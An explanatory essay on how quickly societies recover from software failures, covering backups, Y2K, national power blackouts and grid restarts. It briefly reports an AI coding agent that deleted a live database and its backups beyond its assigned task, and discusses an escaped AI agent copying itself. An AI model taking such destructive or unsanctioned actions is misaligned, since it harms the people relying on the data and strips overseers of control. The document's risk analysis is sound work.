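Backups let engineers rebuild a database as it stood at an earlier moment. Engineers commonly take a full copy every night and log each change made after it. To recover from an error, they load the copy and replay the log up to the minute before the error. Many companies also run a live duplicate on another machine. This protects them if the first machine breaks, but not against a mistaken deletion, because the duplicate repeats the deletion within seconds.

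In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores programmers' code, accidentally deleted the main database while trying to repair a live duplicate of it. None of GitLab's five ways of copying its data worked as intended. The company recovered because somebody had happened to make a copy for a test about six hours earlier. Customers permanently lost the changes they had made to the database after that copy.

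UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost its working systems in May 2024. Google staff had left a field blank when they set up the fund's private cloud, which gave it an unintended one-year lifespan. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the cloud and its duplicate at a second site. Members could not see their accounts for about a week. UniSuper also kept backups with another provider, which helped it recover.

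The number of backups matters less than whether a single command, account or company can delete them all. The AI agent that destroyed DataTalks.Club's database also deleted its automatic backups, because both belonged to the same cloud account. No large bank or national health service has yet lost every copy of its records this way, but such a loss would be permanent.

The amount of data also affects how long recovery takes. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days, so an organisation with perfect backups can still be out of action for longer than its customers can wait.

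### Machines that survive the fault

A crashed computer usually works again once someone corrects its software, so the permanent damage is close to zero. This is much less true of devices that can receive a correction only through the software that failed. In August 2017 LockState, an American maker of internet-connected door locks, sent about 500 locks an update meant for a different model. The locks could no longer go online to fetch a correction, and customers had to post parts back or wait for replacements. This was a nuisance with 500 locks, but the same mistake in tens of millions of electricity meters would leave a utility short of spare parts and people to fit them.

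Engineers have traditionally not relied on software alone to keep dangerous equipment safe. They add a separate mechanism that puts the equipment into its safest state when the software or the power fails. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) gives the example of level-crossing gates, which drop shut if they lose electricity, so a failure delays drivers but keeps them off the track.

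Software faults can injure or kill people when such mechanisms are missing. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six known patients, several of whom died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had at least one of the same software faults, but independent hardware blocked the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer had left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

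The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to apply the same tradition to AI. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, and argues that the companies that build and use it can prevent most accidents with familiar methods. A system can fall back on a fixed rule when it malfunctions. A "circuit breaker" can halt it when some measurement passes a safe limit, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Companies can give an AI agent access only to what its task requires, and can design software so that people can undo the agent's changes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them.

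They also think companies have good reasons to make this effort. Cruise, a driverless-car company, deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Adoption is slower in areas such as medicine because of regulation and the difficulty of testing. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases on the wards.

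This is a good argument that the means of preventing large accidents exist, but a weaker one that people will use them. Grigorev's coding agent had permission to destroy the live course platform even though its task was to move a different website. Limited access is supposed to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device, which they say could cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They propose keeping any one company from gaining so much control and investing in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that governments have done little of this so far.

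### Working by hand

The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was short largely because the power companies sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. Johansmeyer counts the blackout as evidence that cyber damage is easy to reverse, but it was easy in this case because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had staff who knew how to use them.

Manual work also has limited capacity. If clerks with paper forms can handle 30% of the normal workload, the other 70% piles up or goes elsewhere. A shop can tolerate that for a day. A hospital can postpone routine operations for a few days, but the patients it turns away get sicker.

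The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the hardest job, taking over when something unusual happens, and deprives them of the daily practice they need to do it well. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying manually at that height.

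The sensors on flight 447 worked again within about a minute, well before the crash. People died because the handover to manual control failed. Few organisations would have only four minutes to switch to manual work, but many no longer employ the people who ran things on paper, and a written procedure that nobody has practised is a poor substitute for them.

### When something does resist the repair

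We can expect faster recovery from an accident than from an attack, mainly because nobody is trying to prolong the accident. Software can still obstruct a repair unintentionally. In September 2010 Facebook went down for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in over four years. Facebook's *More Details on Today's Outage* (2010) explains that an automatic system looked for invalid settings in the company's cache, a store of temporary copies, and replaced them from the master copy. Engineers then changed the master copy to a value that the system treated as invalid. Every machine tried to correct the setting at the same moment, and the requests overwhelmed a group of databases. The machines treated each resulting error as another invalid setting, so the requests continued even after the engineers had corrected the master copy. The engineers had to shut down the whole site to stop them.

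Security measures can also slow recovery. Facebook said after its 2021 outage that its defences against intruders had slowed its own staff, but it judged the tradeoff worthwhile because intruders are a daily problem and such outages are rare.

AI could create an obstacle that is harder to overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the possibility that an agent escapes and copies itself, but they treat it separately from accidents, as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Yet an escape that no person wanted is still an accident. Engineers would delete the agent and find it running somewhere else. This last premise would fail most completely in that case, which Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about accidents does not cover.

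### The test of Y2K

In the late 1990s many experts predicted that the Y2K problem, a common-mode fault (a single flaw shared by many systems) with a known date, would make many sectors fail at once. Early programmers had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might take the year 2000 for 1900. By the mid-1990s two-digit years were in payrolls, bank records, laboratory equipment and alarm systems.

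The OECD warned in 1998 that Y2K might cause 1% to 3% of embedded systems, the chips built into other equipment, to fail. It estimated there were up to 25 billion such chips, and at 25 billion that would mean 250 to 750 million failures. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called Y2K a "worldwide collective crisis". Some people stored canned food and bottled water. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year.

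Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimates the American cost at 100 billion dollars, including 8.5 billion in federal money. Quiggin cites a worldwide cost of as much as 500 billion.

Very little happened, though the committee knew of hundreds of failures, including late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards, trouble with emergency calls in a few places and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, in The Irish Times, reports that an American spy satellite system was out for a few days. The true number of failures was certainly higher, since nobody had a reason to advertise a fault they had already fixed, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some there. But a power grid or banking system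 could hardly have collapsed without anyone noticing.

People still disagree about why Y2K caused so little disruption. The committee judged that the repairs were necessary and worked. Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have waited to see what broke, then fixed it. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither suffered noticeably more than the United States.

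The committee gave several explanations. Late starters had copied the methods of the early ones and repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Many organisations had set their computers' clocks back, while others had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over New Year. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping without them. These explanations are all plausible, but some support Quiggin's argument, because turning back a clock costs far less than rewriting millions of lines of code.

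Quiggin also argues from timing that no critical systems should have been expected to fail in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many in 2000, but no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999. The inference is weak because, if failures occur independently, seeing none in 1999 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as three, and so with five or six in 2000. The lack of failures in 1999 was also partly a result of the spending he criticises, since many organisations had already finished their repairs.

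Both sides are probably right, but about different machines. Quiggin acknowledges in *Y2K*, a later retrospective, that programmers in large organisations found and fixed plenty of real bugs in business software. Without those fixes, there would have been many more wrong bills and late payments. The feared physical breakdown depended on embedded chips, where the risk seems to have been low all along. Tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower than the 2% to 3% that experts had projected about a year earlier. Nobody has done the careful study that would settle the matter, and both sides were judging their own records, since the committee had pressed for the repairs and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would go wrong.

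The number of machines that contain a flaw can be a poor guide to the size of a disaster. In the case of Y2K, most of the chips either did not use the date or did nothing important with it. Y2K is weaker evidence about how quickly people recover from a surprise, because engineers knew the exact hour years in advance and thousands of them were at work when it came.

### When the case holds

The recoverability argument is strong for an office network, an airline's booking system or a social media site, because people can do without these for longer than engineers need to repair them. Losses stay modest as long as the repair takes much less time than people can manage on substitutes such as paper forms, stored fuel or a rival's service. An outage becomes dangerous when it outlasts the substitutes, which can happen after four minutes in an aircraft and after several days in a hospital that runs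 on a generator.

The expectation that failures will end quickly also depends on safeguards failing independently. If five safeguards each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, all five would fail together once in 100,000 accidents. Facebook's main network, emergency network, diagnostic tools and door badges all failed on the same afternoon because they depended on the backbone or on one another. The calculation underestimates the risk when safeguards share a dependency, which engineers often discover during the outage itself.

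So this argument holds when the fault can't reach a clean copy of the software and data, engineers can deliver that copy without using the failed system, and trained people or separate safety equipment can prevent serious harm in the meantime. A power failure makes all of these conditions harder to meet, because the telephones, fuel pumps and computers that a repair crew needs also run on electricity.

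## Can a software fault bring down a power grid?

A software fault can help black out a whole country, as one probably did in Chile in February 2025, when digital protection equipment disconnected a healthy power line. The evidence from the other large blackouts is more mixed. In the United States and Canada in 2003, a bug hid the danger from people who could have acted on it. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, investigators found bad settings and weak rules but named no bug.

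### What keeps a grid running

Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because the grid itself stores very little. Most grids use alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and Chile and 60 in North America. The turbines of conventional power stations spin in step with these cycles. The turbines slow down and the frequency falls when the stations produce too little electricity, and the reverse happens when they produce too much.

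In the first moments after a sudden shortfall, the frequency changes at a rate of about

df/dt = −f₀d / 2H

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the shortfall as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. With f₀ = 50, a 10% shortfall and H = 5, the frequency falls by half a hertz per second. If nothing stopped the fall, the frequency would take five seconds to reach 47.5 Hz, where Chile's rules allow generators to disconnect, and no person could react in that time. Other generators normally raise their output, and automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied, which engineers call load shedding.

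Voltage is a separate problem from frequency, which is nearly the same across a connected grid. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Some generators and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

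Protective relays guard the equipment by measuring current, voltage or frequency and opening a circuit breaker when a reading passes a limit. Old relays were mechanical, but most new ones are small computers, and engineers set the limits in software.

When a relay disconnects a line, its power moves to the remaining lines almost instantly. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can lose any one large line or generator without overloading another, a rule called N-1. A cascade of failures can start when two large parts fail together, or when a second fails before operators have restored that margin. Relays disconnect the overloaded lines, and the grid may split into one area with too much generation and another with too little. Protective equipment then disconnects generators because the frequency or voltage is abnormal, which worsens the imbalance until the region loses power.

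### Chile: relays that disconnected a healthy line

At 15:15 on 25 February 2025, breakers opened on both circuits of Chile's main north-south line, which was carrying about 1,800 megawatts (MW), or 90% of its capacity. Nothing was wrong with the line. The national grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), traces the event to line differential protection, in which relays at the two ends of a line compare the current entering with the current leaving. A difference suggests that current is escaping through a short circuit, so the relays disconnect the line.

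The comparison needs a communications channel between the two ends, and the main channel had failed. The line's owner, Interchile, had reported the failure at 1:35 that afternoon, according to AméricaEconomía. A second set of relays was protecting the line over a backup channel. The first set tripped while its channel was coming back and the relays were resynchronising. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by one of the coordinator's managers, attributes the trip to a manual attempt to resynchronise the equipment.

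A timing error could produce this result. If the measurements from one end of the line lag by δ seconds, two identical currents of size I and frequency f appear to differ by as much as 2I|sin(πfδ)|. At 50 Hz, a lag of 3.3 milliseconds makes the apparent difference as large as the current itself. This may not have happened in Chile. When the coordinator published its study in March 2025, Interchile said it did not yet know why the relays had tripped.

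The second set of relays could not have helped, because it is there in case the first set fails to disconnect a damaged line, and either set can open the breakers by itself. Chile was following the N-1 rule, but this did not help either, because the same fault affected the relays on both circuits and the grid lost two large parts at once.

The power surged onto weaker parallel lines, which also disconnected, and within two seconds the grid had split in two. The south lost about 2,100 MW of supply from the north. Another 1,450 MW of generation then disconnected earlier than it should have, which made the shortfall about two thirds larger. Load shedding partly failed, apparently because the districts it cut off contained small solar plants as well as customers. The south collapsed within about five seconds and the north about four minutes later, leaving the country's entire demand of 11,066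 MW unserved. The coordinator's documents disagree about why the north collapsed. The failure study attributes it to high voltage, and Velar attributes it to low frequency.

In *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (2026), Velar, Espinoza and colleagues simulated the same line trip with all generators and emergency systems operating as the rules required. They concluded that the collapse could probably have been avoided. The coordinator has some interest in this result because it shifts responsibility towards the equipment's owners, but Velar reports that simulations by Chilean universities reached a similar conclusion. The false trip started the cascade, which became a national blackout because a lot of other equipment also failed to operate as required.

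### 2003: an alarm that stopped working

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described the sequence of events in its 2004 final report.

FirstEnergy's control room used software from GE Energy that sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. The software contained a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed, and the backup server, which had inherited the stalled program, failed 13 minutes later. The operators did not realise they had lost their alarms.

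Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility telephoned about one line, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and dismissed the warning. Just before 16:06, a relay on another major line measured low voltage and high current, which resembles a short circuit, and disconnected the line. The cascade that followed ended within about seven minutes.

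The bug harmed the grid only indirectly, by depriving the operators of nearly two hours in which they could have acted. The task force thought cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines disconnected would have prevented the wider blackout. Better alarms might not have been enough, though, because the task force also criticised the operators' training, the overgrown trees and the regional coordinator's monitoring. GE said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without encountering the bug, which suggests ordinary testing is poor at catching faults of this kind.

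The task force cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion in American losses. Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* (2012) estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Those figures put the blackout in the first tier (serious disaster), well short of a national catastrophe.

### Settings that thousands of devices share

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Many inverters come from the same few manufacturers and have similar settings, so one disturbance can make thousands of them disconnect within a second.

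A software error disconnected about 700 MW of solar power in southern California on 16 August 2016. Smoke and heat from the Blue Cut Fire had caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Relays cleared each one quickly, but after one of them the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar power in total. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the region's grids, investigated the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The 700 MW disconnected because inverters had calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, when the actual frequency never went below about 59.87 Hz. They had based the calculation on a very short piece of the electrical wave, which the short circuit had distorted, and they were set to disconnect immediately. Most of the other inverters stopped briefly because the voltage was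 low, as their makers intended.

No customers lost power. Manufacturers made a simple repair, adding a delay of several seconds so that a momentary misreading would no longer disconnect the panels. Losing the same amount of solar power on a small island grid, or during a heat wave with few reserves, could have been much more serious.

### Spain and Portugal: a cascade of high voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across continental Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity. In its final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of many factors.

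The grid had been unsteady for half an hour, with power twice swinging back and forth between regions. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

Renewable plants then made the voltage rise worse. Under Spanish rules, many of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. If a plant absorbs 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, a 500 MW cut in output leaves an extra 100 units of reactive power on the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the final minute or so. Some rooftop solar systems also disconnected because of the high voltage.

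ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides from the panel's press briefing, gives the timing of the largest losses:

| Time | Generation lost | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces, including Segovia and Seville |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but it was meant to correct low frequency. It could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further.

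Settings mattered a great deal because some plants had overvoltage limits lower than the rules required, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, since Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. Portugal's limit for normal operation was 420 kilovolts. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

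Software was involved in this blackout only because settings are part of a device's software. The machines largely worked as people had configured them, but the settings were wrong or badly coordinated. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had already called for a review of overvoltage settings. It had reason to stress the generators' part, since the expert panel later criticised the manual switching of reactors on Red Eléctrica's own network. The panel's simulations support a broader explanation, that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the collapse even with the other faults.

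### Northern Virginia: demand that disappeared

Customers can also disconnect at the same time. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a wire pulled out of its fitting on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, apparently because a badly tightened joint had overheated. This caused a short circuit, which relays removed within about a twentieth of a second. Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt recreated the short circuit.

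Data centres responded to the disturbances by switching to their own backup supplies. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings on the event from the local utility, Dominion Energy, and the regional grid operator, PJM. The data centres first took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid, which raised its voltage. Another 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. PJM's measured demand fell by about 3,800 MW, compared with about 1,500 MW in similar events in 2024 and 2025.

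NERC's review of the 2024 event found that some data centres' power systems counted voltage disturbances and switched to backup after three within a minute. The 2026 sequence fits that explanation, because the first large loss came just after a series of failed reconnections, but the preliminary findings do not confirm it. PJM thinks the settings are too cautious, and Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

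The second wave resembled the Spanish cascade on a small scale, because high voltage made equipment disconnect, and those disconnections could have raised the voltage further. No wide blackout followed. PJM serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., so 3,800 MW was only 3.8% of its demand. PJM is also part of a much larger grid, and its exports to neighbours rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW within 30 seconds. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, only 0.15% above normal. Automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down, PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

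The next loss could be larger. The two clusters of data centres in northern Virginia can draw up to about 6,400 MW in total if they peak together, and the area is still growing. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit its first rules for such customers by 31 December 2026. Those rules will not yet say how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load* (2026).

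AI companies rent or own many data centres, but no AI system needed to malfunction for this to happen. If AI increases the number of large data centres with similar power equipment, the fault they share can become more dangerous, even if AI controls no part of the grid.

### Why the equipment usually survives

Blackouts often happen because protective relays work as designed. A relay disconnects a generator or transformer before it overheats or breaks, and if enough relays do this at once, the grid loses power but is mostly undamaged. Spain's whole transmission network was running again by about four the next morning, which would have been impossible if the cascade had destroyed many large transformers. In the loss formula, this kind of blackout has a very large N but a small D.

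Generator owners have an incentive to choose sensitive settings, which protect their machines, because they do not pay for a blackout that spreads across a country. Insensitive settings help the grid ride through a disturbance but put more strain on the machines. Data centre owners in Northern Virginia have the same incentive, since they would much rather start a backup generator than risk their computers.

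Relays protect poorly against slow wear of the kind that ruined the turbines in Arnold and Toner's hypothetical scenario, and they provide no protection if somebody has switched them off or entered the wrong limits. Software can also issue a harmful command through the protective equipment itself.

In a 2007 test known as Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used remote commands to reconnect a diesel generator to the grid while the two were out of step. The grid forced the generator back into step so violently that it broke down within minutes, smoking and throwing off parts.

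Aurora was a deliberate attack on one fairly small generator. Faulty software could do the same damage by accident if it reconnected a generator at the wrong moment and the separate device that checks for matching frequency and timing was missing or wrongly set. To cause a national shortage of equipment, this kind of failure would have to happen at many large plants before anyone noticed the first, and no such event is on record. The most plausible accidental cause is a bad update to a common type of relay, because one company could send the same mistake to hundreds of sites.

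### What an AI system would have to control

Continental Europe's grid operators keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW. An AI system that managed about 430,000 home car chargers, at 7 kilowatts each, could switch that much demand on or off at once. The 3,000 MW figure is a useful guide to scale, but smaller losses can also be dangerous. Spain had lost roughly 2,500 MW of generation when its grid disconnected from the rest of Europe. The reserve didn't prevent this because it was meant to correct frequency, and the problem was voltage.

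To repeat the Chilean accident, an AI system would need authority to open breakers or change relay settings on at least two major lines, and a way around independent checks. A simple device outside the AI's control could prevent a second line from being disconnected while the first was out, or engineers could try every new setting on one line before using it on others. Even if these checks failed, the Chilean simulations suggest that a grid with working load shedding and correctly set generators would probably survive.

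An AI tool would need much less authority to repeat the 2003 accident. A tool that sorts alarms could drop the important ones, or summarise them wrongly, without operating a breaker. Operators would be at risk of missing a problem if they no longer looked at the original list and no separate program checked that alarms were still arriving. A blackout would still require a second problem, such as overgrown trees or a heat wave, during the hours when operators could not see the state of the grid.

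An error in shared settings is probably the easiest of these routes for AI to follow by accident, because nobody has to give it access to a control room first. For example, an engineering firm might use an AI model to write protection settings for hundreds of solar plants, and the model might set the same voltage limit slightly too low in all of them. Each plant would work normally until the grid's voltage rose, and then they could all disconnect at once. Testing the settings against the grid's rules could catch the error, but this safeguard was already weak in Spain without any AI.

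### What grid operators let AI do in 2026

Grid operators have used automation for decades. Relays disconnect lines, control programs adjust generators every few seconds, and load shedding happens without human approval. These systems follow fixed rules set by engineers, so they are not AI in the modern sense.

Published accounts mostly describe AI as an advisory tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and can give operators recommendations in real time. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a tool from an American national laboratory that uses a language model to help operators interpret alarms. That is close to the function that failed in 2003, so it matters whether operators can still see the alarms without the model.

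AI agents are beginning to do office work for grid operators. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that run grid simulations on request and summarise the results. The proposal includes human oversight, partly because of the European Union's AI Act. An error in such a study could lead people to believe that an unsafe plan was safe, though it would not itself trip a power line.

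Some researchers want to automate more of the operators' work. *A-CPES* (2026) notes that some of it has never been automated, including turning a computed solution into a sequence of switching orders, and proposes that AI agents handle the whole process within a framework of authorisation and accountability. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) would allow full automation for routine operation and for corrections that must be instantaneous, but would require human approval for high-impact actions. That division makes sense for slow decisions, but it gives less protection in a cascade like Spain's, where the last 20 seconds left no time for human approval.

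The public evidence is thin, and vendors supply part of it. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid software vendor OATI, reports on a 2026 panel about field experience whose members included California's grid operator. It warns that one wrong recommendation can lead to an outage. None of this evidence describes a grid operator letting a language model open breakers on a live transmission network by itself, although a utility might not announce such a trial.

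Companies outside the control room have more freedom. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses forecasts and machine learning to decide when to charge large batteries and when to sell their power. The software in Arnold and Toner's first scenario had the same kind of control over power stations.

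## How is a dead grid restarted, and what would make it take weeks?

Engineers restart a dead grid from a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, then add lines, larger stations and customers a little at a time. If the equipment is intact and a strong neighbouring grid can supply power, they can finish in less than a day, as Spain and Portugal did in 2025. Venezuela, with a decayed grid and less outside help, took about a week in 2019. A restart would probably take several weeks only if many transformers were destroyed or several lesser problems occurred at once.

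### Starting the first power station

Most power stations need electricity to start up, and they normally draw it from the grid. A coal plant has to run pumps, fans and fuel mills before it can generate, and a large gas turbine needs a motor to bring it up to speed. Nuclear plants also depend on grid power, and when it fails they use emergency generators to keep their reactors cool until it returns.

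A black start begins with a unit that can start without power from the grid. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates and magnetise the main generator. Some gas turbines have their own diesel engines to start them. Large batteries also work if their inverters can create a steady alternating voltage, but the inverters on most solar farms can only follow an existing one.

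These units don't always start when operators need them. The whole state of South Australia lost power in September 2016, and both stations that the grid operator had paid to stand ready failed to restart the system. At one, the diesel generator meant to start the turbine broke down. At the other, a circuit breaker tripped when staff tried to energise a transformer. The state got its power back through a line from neighbouring Victoria.

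### Energising a line

Operators next connect the first unit to a line that leads to a larger plant. During a restart this line carries almost nothing, so the reactive power it produces can push the voltage too high. The amount is about

Q = 2πfCV²

where f is the frequency, C is the line's capacitance and V is its voltage. A 400-kilovolt overhead line produces very roughly 0.6 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per kilometre, so 150 kilometres of it produce about 90. A hydro plant of 150 MW might be able to absorb only half of that. If nothing absorbs the rest, the voltage rises until relays disconnect the line and the restart fails.

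Operators can choose a shorter route, connect a shunt reactor, or run the line at a lower voltage. Reactive power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so running the line at 90% of normal voltage cuts reactive power by 19%.

Switching on a transformer can cause a different problem. Its iron core can saturate, and for a second or so it draws several times its normal current. A relay may respond as if this were a short circuit and disconnect the transformer. This would be minor on a healthy grid, but during a restart it can shut down the only generator running.

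### Adding customers

The generators and the customers they supply now form an electrical island. Operators need some customers early, because large turbines run badly with almost no load and because demand helps hold the voltage down. But they have to add customers in small blocks, because the same added demand makes the frequency fall faster on a small island than on a large grid. Adding a 25 MW block to an island with 500 MW of running generators makes the frequency fall at first by 0.25 Hz per second, by the formula for a sudden shortfall, df/dt = −f₀d/2H (with f₀ = 50 and H = 5). On a 25,000 MW grid, the same block makes it fall by only 0.005 Hz per second.

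PJM tells its operators to limit each block of load to 5% of the running generating capacity. If capacity also grows by 5% with each block, an island needs about 80 blocks to go from 500 MW to 25,000 MW, since 1.05⁸⁰ is roughly 50. At ten minutes a block, that takes about 13 hours. Operators can save time by building several islands at once. Eight islands of 500 MW each would reach the same total in about 38 rounds, or a little over six hours. Real restarts are much less regular, but the first few hundred megawatts matter so much because the capacity already running limits how much load operators can add next.

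Operators also don't know exactly how much demand a block contains. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. After a long outage every house is too cold or too warm, so these appliances all run at once, which engineers call cold load pickup. If each heater normally runs a third of the time, heating demand can rise to as much as three times its usual level. A town that normally uses 25 MW for heating could then draw 75 MW when its power returns, enough to shut down a small power island.

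Rooftop solar panels can cause the opposite error. They reconnect automatically some minutes after the voltage returns, which removes part of the demand that the operators have just balanced.

### Joining the islands

Each island runs at a slightly different frequency. Before operators join two of them, the voltages and frequencies have to match closely and the waves have to line up. If the frequencies differ by Δf, the waves line up once every 1/Δf seconds. With a difference of 0.1 Hz, they line up every ten seconds and stay within ten degrees of each other for only about half a second. Automatic devices therefore check the match and time the closing of the breaker. In the Aurora test, an extreme example of what these devices prevent, researchers destroyed a generator by reconnecting it out of step.

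Joining islands makes the grid steadier, because each new block is then a smaller share of the total. But operators also have the most to lose at this point, because a bad connection can bring down two large islands and undo half a day's work. If the first unit fails to start, by comparison, they lose only some minutes before trying another.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in opposite orders. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides by ENTSO-E's expert panel, Spain first drew power from France and Morocco and later added black starts at its own plants. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and later got help from Spain.

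The blackout began at 12:33 Spanish time. Spain began restoring power at 12:44, according to EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), an early summary by an American electricity research institute. By 13:30 France had re-energised a line into Catalonia. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that France supplied 700 MW within minutes and eventually up to 2,000 MW, while Morocco sent 900 MW. Together they could cover more than a tenth of Spain's demand of about 25,000 MW.

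Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, but several others had failed. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, and these regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units did not start, and some islands were hard to keep stable because operators could not control the solar and wind plants connected to them. Voice links failed at local network companies and power stations, although the national grid operators' systems kept working.

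Portugal had a narrower margin. Its first two attempts to restart its grid failed. EPRI reports that two plants then started successfully, at 16:11 and 17:26, more than three and a half hours after the blackout began. One of them, Tapada do Outeiro, is a 990 MW gas-fired power plant that Portugal keeps purely as a reserve. If neither plant had started, Portugal would have had to wait for power from Spain. At 18:36 operators connected the Portuguese grid to Spain's, which gave it the steadier frequency of the European grid.

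The transmission network was fully restored at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain, roughly 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse. Restoring power to customers took longer. By 22:00, 421 of Spain's 680 transmission substations were working (62%), but they met only 43% of expected demand, according to figures in Carbon Brief. Linnert and colleagues put the share of demand met at about 51% by 23:00 and 99.95% by 07:00. According to EPRI's early data, the last customers got power back after 23 hours.

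Gas plants supplied much of the power for the restart. Their output reached about 12,000 MW, up from about 5,000 MW before the blackout. The four nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely and did not contribute to the restart. Emergency generators ran their cooling systems.

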